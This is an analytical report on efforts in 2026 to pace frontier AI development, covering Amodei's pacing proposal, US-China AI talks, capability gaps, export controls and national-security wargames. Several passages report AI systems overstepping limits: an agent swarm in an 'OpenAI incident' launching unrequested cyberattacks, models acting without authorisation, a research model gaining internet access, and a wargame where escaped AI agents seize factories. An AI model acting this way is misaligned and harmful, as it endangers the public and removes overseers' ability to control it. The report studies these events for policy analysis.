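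In Pacing the Frontier (2026), published in July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. By September there were 1,386 signatories, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explains that the signatories wanted governments to have the tools ready before anyone needed them. They did not call for a pause. According to The Decoder, they also disagreed among themselves.

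Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that development may need to slow, though no laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind. If the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma, as the headline says, only outside enforcement would make them slow down. If they are in a trust dilemma, a public statement can help by showing each company what people at the others think. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed one partly to establish this kind of "common knowledge". He also wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

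The companies' replies committed them to little. Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement. OpenAI said only that AI development might "at some point in the future" speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a swarm of agents in the OpenAI incident had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous AI might behave. Now he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly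 reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

| Step | Who acts | How far it had got in September |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, with access like an employee's | Each developer | Anthropic committed itself to this, and OpenAI promised to follow |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Developers in democracies, with government help | Proposed |
| Agreements with authoritarian governments | The United States and other democracies | Proposed |

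Amodei's competitors supported him quickly. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Musk also wanted competitors to review each other's models before release, while Hassabis wanted an industry-wide standards body to test them. All these ideas would make cheating easier to detect, but none sets a pace for development, and no company promised to keep to one.

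Some developers did stop for short periods. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. Both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time. In August, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

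These pauses weaken the claim that no company can stop alone. OpenAI paused alone when it saw a specific danger and knew roughly what it had to fix. But a two-week pause gives up very little of a lead, and OpenAI resumed once it had improved its containment. Slowing for a year or two while competitors carry on would be a much bigger sacrifice, and no frontier developer has tried it.

### Who would keep the lead?

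Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead over China, which limits how much delay pacing can achieve. Suppose American companies are a year ahead and, at full speed, would reach a dangerous level of capability in one more year. China, at full speed, would reach it in two. American companies could therefore take two years instead of one without falling behind, a delay of one year. In general, the delay can't be longer than the lead. In June, Leicht thought the best open-source developers were four months behind. If China is about that far behind, pacing would add only about four months.

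According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Amodei wants to widen the lead over China through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, an end to smuggling and remote access, and better protection against model theft. He thinks these measures could do so over the next three to five years. They would allow more time for safety work, but they would also give Beijing good reason to see pacing as a plan to keep China behind.

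In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, the leader gives up its lead by waiting, or by moving only as fast as safety allows, while the follower races to catch up. The two then pace together. A follower has much more reason to accept these terms than a deal that slows everyone equally and leaves it permanently behind.

The charge that pacing protects incumbents raises the same question. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among critics who have warned that government intervention could mainly benefit the leading firms. Horowitz's firm invests in start-ups, so he has an interest too. But the worry is reasonable. Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, and he acknowledges that some useful coordination would be legally challenging without government support. In most industries,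 regulators would be suspicious of competitors who agreed to improve their products more slowly.

Whether the charge is fair depends on what the rules would limit. A ceiling on capability that rises with safety research would let smaller developers catch up with the leaders, while a limit on each company's rate of progress would preserve the leaders' advantage for as long as the limit lasted. Amodei says that pacing need not sacrifice developers' "commercial advantage", which sounds closer to a limit on the rate of progress.

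### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached by the time it was written, and reports that the Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed.

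The two sides also wanted different things from those talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing seemed to treat them as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing security risks. Beijing may therefore value a dialogue on AI even if it produces few results.

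Trump and Xi agreed to start a new official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. Expectations for the new talks were low. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, thought the first meeting might settle basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

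The leaders' September summit in Washington produced the firmest commitments so far. In a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the United States announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. China also announced the channel and the November dialogue in writing, though its statement was only a page long, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

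Trump ruled out anything more ambitious. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that China wanted to stop American progress because America was at least a year ahead. Before the summit, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), he had written that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi said that AI should always stay under human control, which is compatible with developing it as fast as possible.

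Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But days before the leaders met on 19 November, Washington tightened its chip controls, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. After the talks, China reported that both sides had pledged more cooperation on AI and would draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that China did not mention chips in its account and that the White House had not yet published one.

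On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he described a narrower promise, that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A drone that picks its own target would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the military agreement.

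| Subject | In writing | Only said |
|---|---|---|
| Official dialogue on AI | Both governments, September | |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | |
| More cooperation on AI | China's account of the Shenzhen talks | |
| Exchange of testing methods | | Bessent expected it, 10 November |
| Humans in military decisions | | Bessent, 20 November |
| Slowing development | | Trump refused, September |

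An incident channel could still prevent a war. A Chinese expert quoted by AI Safety in China warns that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A call over the channel could correct that mistake, if the caller were believed. But the channel would do little to slow a race, because a government can report every accident and still hide how capable its best models are. Exchanging test methods would do more to slow it, particularly if the two sides later exchanged results too.

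Experts in both countries recommend starting small. The same Chinese expert considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow steps such as joint exercises. Kumari reports that Amodei would begin with bans on certain dangerous uses, then move on to testing for acute risks, a global standards body, and perhaps limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He thinks an agreement needs either strong verification or terms so limited that cheating would not give either side an overwhelming military advantage. A limited agreement is easier to sign because it restrains the race less.

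Trade might give both governments a reason to go further. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) describes how each was moving towards shutting out the other's models. Chinese authorities had told users to uninstall Anthropic's, and American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese ones. He proposes that independent auditors test every model for cyber risks, biological risks and loss of control. Models that passed could be sold in both countries. Developers would then have to make their models safe before selling them abroad, and neither government would have to trust the other's intentions. But the scheme would not cover models that a company or an army kept for its own use, and those may be the most dangerous.

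Politics could undo even the modest agreements. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and analysts told CNA that Trump is now less able to deliver what he promised Xi. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The dialogue depends on Trump and Xi's friendship, so it could end as the Geneva talks did.

Britain wants to widen the negotiation. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact". Britain will pursue it in 2027 as leader of the G20, which includes both superpowers. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The companies Fudenberg and Koh describe need disclosure and independent checks to trust each other, so the compact could help even without a speed limit, provided it applied to models that developers had not yet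 released. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that a British AI law should wait until countries agree on international principles, so Britain does not plan to go first either.

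## What sudden changes in capability do to alliances

An agreed slowdown would keep the capability gap between leaders and followers fairly steady. Without one, a single new model can widen or narrow the gap within days, which changes the value of whatever a superpower or company has offered its partners. Each actor's best choice depends on the gap's size and whether it is growing or shrinking.

| Actor | Large or growing gap | Small or shrinking gap |
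|---|---|---|
| Leading superpower | Ration its best models and demand loyalty for them | Sell widely before customers turn to the follower |
| Following superpower | Give models away to win users | Protect its best models, which others now want |
| Middle power | Secure access while the leader still needs something from it | Buy from both sides |
| Leading developer | Bargain harder with its government | Cut prices or lobby for protection |
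| Following developer | Publish weights, since few would pay for a weaker model | Charge for access |

Governments and companies can respond only to the capability gap they see. A leader that hides its best model may lose allies who think the follower has nearly caught up, but it is less likely to frighten a rival into a preventive attack. A follower that looks closer to the leader than it is may win customers but also provoke tighter chip controls.

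### How far behind the followers are

Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. This roughly tracks the gap between China and the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale. He takes an open-weight model's score and counts the days since a public closed model first reached it. Epoch AI does something similar with its own index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* look only at cybersecurity. (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

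| Estimate | Ability | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General, best Chinese model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General, best American model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

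The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag has grown by a day each day since then and will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears.

Public tests may also understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Some countries also could not run the best open models, even though the weights are free. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the leading one.

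The faster costs fall, the sooner everyone else can afford a capability that already exists. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $5,900 in two.

Frontier AI has been improving faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, analysed OpenAI's published data on 13 of its models. The data track log-perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text, in this case OpenAI's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A follower can therefore stay the same number of months behind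 while the difference in ability grows. On this measure, a three-month lag would have meant a gap of about 0.006 at the old pace and 0.039 at the new one.

This measure covers only pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training, so a follower could catch up considerably without improving its pretraining.

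Unreleased models make the true gap uncertain. Raschka can date only public releases, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The true gap is the published gap plus the time the leader kept its model private, minus the time the follower kept its own private. If an American company held a model back for five months and a Chinese company held back its equivalent for one, a published gap of three months would mean a true gap of seven.

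Outsiders have recently learned a little more about where OpenAI and Anthropic stand. OpenAI published its data in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, accepting that competitors would see its position because it considered shared safety measures more urgent. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with the equivalent curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automated AI research are also getting harder to measure. An ally would most want to know about those abilities when judging whether the American lead is compounding.

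### Leads that grow and leads that fade

A lead grows if the leader's AI does more and more of the research that improves it. Some evidence suggests this has begun. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, with Claude writing much of it, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI thinks AI could bring many pretraining advances in quick succession as soon as 2027.

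The acceleration of 2026 is weak evidence of a self-reinforcing lead. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the delayed research and extra computing power all at once. If so, the company was partly catching up, and a similar jump need not follow.

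A lead fades if followers can copy the capability or if it soon becomes cheap. Falling costs and published discoveries mainly help followers that only need a certain capability, rather than those trying to catch up with the leader, because the leader benefits too.

Suppose a superpower offers a middle power its best models for two years, on condition that the middle power gives up the rival superpower's technology. Giving it up would cost the middle power 12 units in lost trade every six months. In the first six months, the models are worth 10 units more than anything it could get without the deal. Every six months after that, this advantage either grows by half or shrinks by half.

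| Half-year | Value if the lead compounds | Value if the lead erodes | Cost of loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Second | 15 | 5 | 12 |
| Third | 22.5 | 2.5 | 12 |
| Fourth | 33.75 | 1.25 | 12 |
| Total | 81.25 | 18.75 | 48 |

The country gains about 33 from the deal if the lead compounds and loses about 29 if it erodes, but the first half-year looks the same either way. If the country thinks both outcomes are equally likely, signing at once is worth 2 on average, while waiting half a year and signing only if the advantage has grown is worth about 18. An uncertain country should therefore hedge at first, provided the offer stays open and it can tell which way the gap is moving. The superpower has a reason to set a deadline. Hidden models make waiting less useful, because the country may learn little from it.

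As its lead compounds, the patron also needs its allies less and becomes less reliable. Suppose the chance that it honours the deal falls from 100% in the first half-year to 75%, 50% and 25% in the next three, and the country cannot win back its lost trade. The offer is then worth about 41 and still costs 48, so the country would do better to refuse, even if it were certain that the lead would compound.

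### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek seemed to narrow the gap with the best closed models when it published R1's weights on 20 January 2025. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind them. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors wondered whether frontier AI needed so many chips. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

Several American partners acted against DeepSeek's app within weeks of R1's release. Italy's data protection authority blocked it, Taiwan and Australia barred it from government devices, and South Korean ministries cut off access. These governments were mainly worried about data and security, and private companies could still download the model and run it themselves. The United States later halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip for three months, although officials had been worried about the chip before R1.

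The big American cloud firms kept increasing their spending on data centres rather than concluding that they needed fewer chips. In August 2025 OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since 2019, which gave customers an American alternative to the Chinese ones. The Chinese government publicly embraced DeepSeek's founder and reportedly restricted the travel of leading AI researchers.

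No government changed sides. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, found in 2026 that R1 had been used little for paid work. The model seems to have had much more effect on beliefs about what Chinese developers could do than on what customers bought.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview widened the gap. It scored roughly eight points higher on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index than the model the company had released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about half a year. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so most governments had to judge the model's abilities from the company's account.

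The lead brought the White House and Anthropic closer together, at least briefly, despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon. But it also resulted in the June export controls.

Being an American ally was not enough to get access to Mythos. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that the model was still available only to some "trusted" American organisations, though the controls on its public counterpart, Fable, had ended. Allies did get a warning in June, when the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone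 could keep such capabilities away from malicious users.

If AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag applied to Mythos, open models would have matched it between August and November. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Finding unknown flaws, as Mythos did, is harder. But a country that had traded its independence for early access to such a model would have had only a short head start over ordinary criminals.

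Two people told Reuters that Chinese officials feared Washington might use Mythos against China. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity firm 360, said that the country needed its own Mythos. Unlike American allies, China could not hope to get access eventually, so the American lead gave it a stronger reason to build and protect its own models.

### Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3, the first Chinese model to lead a widely watched coding ranking run by Arena. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, early assessments put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Days before the release, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese laboratories had too little compute to reach the frontier.

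K3 may have changed perceptions more than it changed the trend. Raschka puts it 95 days behind at release. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi guessed six months and noted that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly what one would have predicted from earlier Chinese progress. K3 was also unusually large, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and not especially cheap. The Decoder gives its average cost as $0.94 a task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

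Americans disagreed about how to respond to Kimi K3. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, describes an argument in Silicon Valley over whether to prohibit Chinese open models. David Sacks warned against slowing American developers with heavy regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Start-ups that wanted cheap models lobbied the White House, as did laboratories that wanted protection from those models.

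By November, American companies and officials had made it harder for Chinese developers to stay close behind their American rivals. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation. Better safeguards had helped delay the next flagship model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Washington's November rule then required licences for computing services above the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips. Moonshot, which rents much of its computing power abroad, expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all of that access.

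As OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to copy, Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's, according to a person familiar with the matter. It also tried harder to rent chips in Europe, which could put European data centre owners under the same American scrutiny as Malaysian ones. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore, even though Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica.

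In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan says he expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term. But he thinks the curbs could eventually make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions, because developers will have to learn to train on Chinese chips. A middle power that commits to Washington because the American lead is growing in 2027 may therefore find that Chinese suppliers are more independent a few years later.

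### Beijing guards its own models

China gained influence abroad by giving away good models, but it became more cautious about doing so as its models neared the frontier. Reuters reported in July that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over the previous month to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Officials also discussed making leaks of AI technology a national security offence. These meetings began before K3's release, so K3 cannot have prompted them. Fear of Mythos and a wish to keep valuable technology at home are better explanations. *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) reported wider plans later that month, after K3's success.

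The ministry published a draft on 16 October. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export a large model's weights or core technology if the model met any of three conditions:

| Condition | Chinese models affected |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | No released model; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
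| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 |
| Among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use | Unclear, because rankings disagree |

The draft would exempt weights that are already public, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules are final. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* adds that open-source exports would get streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences. Exporters already have to register, but Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reported within ten days that two developers had clearance to take models abroad. Beijing appears more interested in having the power to stop a release than in using it now.

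Developers have responded in different ways. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship model without publishing the weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro but reduced its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Some countries chose Chinese models to avoid depending on Washington, and China's draft export controls would change what they depend on. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and online services. But a Chinese company can switch off a service, unlike a model that foreigners have already downloaded. Chinese companies that run models in their own data centres abroad might also get automatic licences. That would favour Chinese cloud firms over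 local ones, much as Washington's chip rule favours American firms.

### Which ties hold

None of these episodes moved a government from one coalition to the other. Japan, India and Australia stay close to the United States largely because they worry about China's military power, and a better Chinese coding model does not reduce that worry. The official dialogue between Washington and Beijing also survived K3 and the November chip rule, probably because it commits neither side to a particular pace. A pacing plan meant to preserve the American lead would be much more fragile, because a new Chinese model that halved the lead would also halve the possible delay.

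Governments tightened their hold on their own developers both when the capability gap widened and when it narrowed. Washington took control of access when an American company pulled ahead, and Beijing began to do the same when Chinese companies caught up. As a developer becomes strong enough to act as an independent power, it also becomes more valuable to its government.

Commercial ties changed fastest. Customers switched models within days of the June order against Anthropic, and Moonshot looked for new places to rent chips within weeks of the November rule. Bargains in which an ally offers loyalty in exchange for access to models therefore look especially weak. After a sudden advance, the patron may decide that its best model is too dangerous to share, and once followers catch up, the ally could download a comparable model without the bargain. Bargains over chipmaking machines should last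 longer, because a new model does not quickly replace a factory.

These were shifts of a few months, and none gave anyone a decisive strategic advantage. A more serious test of alliances may already have begun. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that in early December 2026, American security agencies and eight large technology companies, including several direct competitors, urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after sudden advances in cryptography. If one country's AI could break the codes other governments rely on, even a three-month lead would be enough time to read many secrets, and allies would want to know whether their own had been read.

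## What players choose in crisis exercises

No government has yet faced a rival with a decisive lead in AI, so the events of 2026 can't show whom a government would turn to in that position. Some researchers therefore give officials and experts a fictional crisis and record what they decide.

RAND runs a long series of such exercises called "Day After AGI". Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where the heads of the main American security departments agree on advice for the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The exercise lasts two hours, needs no preparation and has two turns. In each turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players discuss options drawn up by their fictional staff and recommend one to the president. The crisis usually gets worse in the second turn. Afterwards,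 analysts review the notes to find the judgments that the players' decisions depended on.

Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with over 1,400 player hours, or roughly 13 people per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. Individual scenarios have far fewer runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs, with 119 players, of a scenario about an AI-generated virus. Two scenarios that bear more directly on alliances had six runs and four runs.

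### Two Moonshots

The scenario that was run six times opens with American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers to be AGI and asks the US government for direct support.

Players first had to decide how much of this to believe. They didn't know whether 12 months was realistic or whether the company's threshold meant much, and the company was asking for help on the strength of its own claim. According to Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, players wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage. What they assumed about this, and about the danger of AI itself, went along with what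 they recommended:

| What a player believed | What the player tended to favour |
|---|---|
| Whoever reaches AGI first gains an advantage | A more aggressive response, even if it made a crisis with China more likely |
| Falling behind China is worse than the threat AI poses to humanity | Speeding up American development or obstructing China's |
| The threat AI poses to humanity is worse | An understanding with China, even if it cost the United States some of its lead |

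Players' choices also depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Someone who thinks AGI gives its owner an immediate advantage will take the company's announcement to mean that time has almost run out. The aggressive responses would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures.

Players often proposed speeding up American AI development by investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. They also suggested giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures would tie the government more closely to developers by supporting them, without taking control of them.

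These results fit the models of joint restraint, in which the choice between racing and pausing depends on how much worse a disaster would be than defeat. Players heard the same news but chose different policies because they disagreed about that comparison. However, their beliefs were not randomly assigned, and a player who already wanted to confront China may have found warnings about AI less convincing for that reason. An understanding with China would also have needed its agreement, and all the players were on the American side.

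### China as enemy or partner

In the scenario with four runs, Robot Insurgency, someone has hacked vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible, and Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, found that players' plans for China depended almost entirely on whom they suspected:

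| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| An AI that has escaped control | Lock down networks quickly before it spreads | Essential partner |

Players saw these responses as incompatible. A week later in the story, they learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and are now taking over factories. A government that had spent that week threatening and mobilising against China would then have to ask China for help. Players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

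The crisis also made the government depend on companies. Players noted that most AI experts work in the private sector, so officials would probably need the laboratories' help to analyse the rogue agents. They would also need network owners to tell them what the agents were doing, and robot manufacturers, some of them foreign, to help shut down the machines.

European officials faced a more awkward version of this dependence, because the state had publicly backed and funded the developer. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises that used the same method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using the developer's fictional frontier model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. Acting against the company meant admitting a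 failure and damaging a national asset. The government also had no reliable way to test the model, so it had to trust the developer's own account of the risks.

Governments that fund a national champion to escape dependence on American firms could end up in this position. The funding can also help them if they require the developer to share information in return, but it gives them no leverage over anyone else. In the second turn, another developer's open-weight model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards, and the government lost the leverage it had in the first turn.

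In all three countries, officials debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with a small group of trusted allies or more widely, possibly with adversaries. They needed other countries' cooperation, but found negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

### Four teams at one table

In the game Intelligence Rising, players represent opponents as well as partners. Two teams play governments, normally those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. The teams commit to their policies and research at the same time, and may keep some secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using dice to settle some uncertain outcomes. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September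 2020 and July 2024.

Players tended to form two national blocs. Those representing the Chinese government and a Chinese company often spent most of their turns planning together, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. The American government had to win its companies over, often with favourable regulation. In quite a few games, American companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. They also hid their actions from their government much more often than Chinese companies did.

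Late in the game, governments often tried to nationalise companies or form partnerships with them. Nationalisation was easier in China. In American partnerships, the company often kept the final decision about deploying its most advanced AI, while the state provided military protection. American players very rarely used the Defense Production Act, apparently because the companies had become too rich and influential by then. The games therefore partly support the two-bloc view, although American developers acted as partners who bargained and sometimes cheated.

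Few games produced a deal between the blocs to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly. When the blocs did reach one, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with significant research capacity chose to defect. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Theft was even more common, and a team that had led for most of the game could lose its advantage near the end because it had neglected security.

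In almost all the games, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay for safety reasons. No team accepted, even though many players knew about AI risk and some worked on it. Some groups paused development earlier in the game, however, often with better results. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that companies can race for so long that pausing is no longer worthwhile.

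Running the games led the facilitators to think that a good outcome often requires an advance agreement that the winner will respect other states' autonomy. Without one, the losing side may feel justified in attacking. The facilitators also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory under such an agreement, but they don't know what would stop the winner from breaking it.

Some of these patterns may come from the rules or the choice of players:

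| Pattern | What may have produced it |
|---|---|
| Companies move faster than governments can regulate | The designers built the game to work this way unless governments act early |
| The United States struggles to nationalise companies | Facilitators made American teams pass extra checks, representing Congress or the courts |
| The Chinese state and its companies act as one | Mostly Western players may have acted out what they expect of China |
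| Countries other than the superpowers hardly matter | None of them has a team |

The designers tried adding other teams in early versions and found that actors with neither advanced AI nor direct authority over those who had it could do little to change the outcome. But a four-team game cannot show whether Japan or the Gulf states would hedge. Even Taiwan appears mainly as a target for blockade or invasion. In around a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led the Chinese team to seize Taiwan's chip factories. This set American companies back significantly, but chip supply disruptions tended to slow AI progress rather than stop it.

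### How much weight the choices can bear

With so few runs, even a unanimous result would leave considerable doubt. If all six Two Moonshots groups had made the same choice, up to 39% of similar groups might still choose differently, at the 95% confidence level. Something that never happened in 43 games could still happen in up to about 7% of similar games. Applying these figures to real governments also assumes that they would behave like the players, which is much harder to defend than the arithmetic.

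RAND's players are closer to government decision-making than most, and have included serving officials and former deputy secretaries. But of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations, and only seven were current or former government principals. RAND's American scenarios also show what the US government might want from China or an ally, but not how either would respond.

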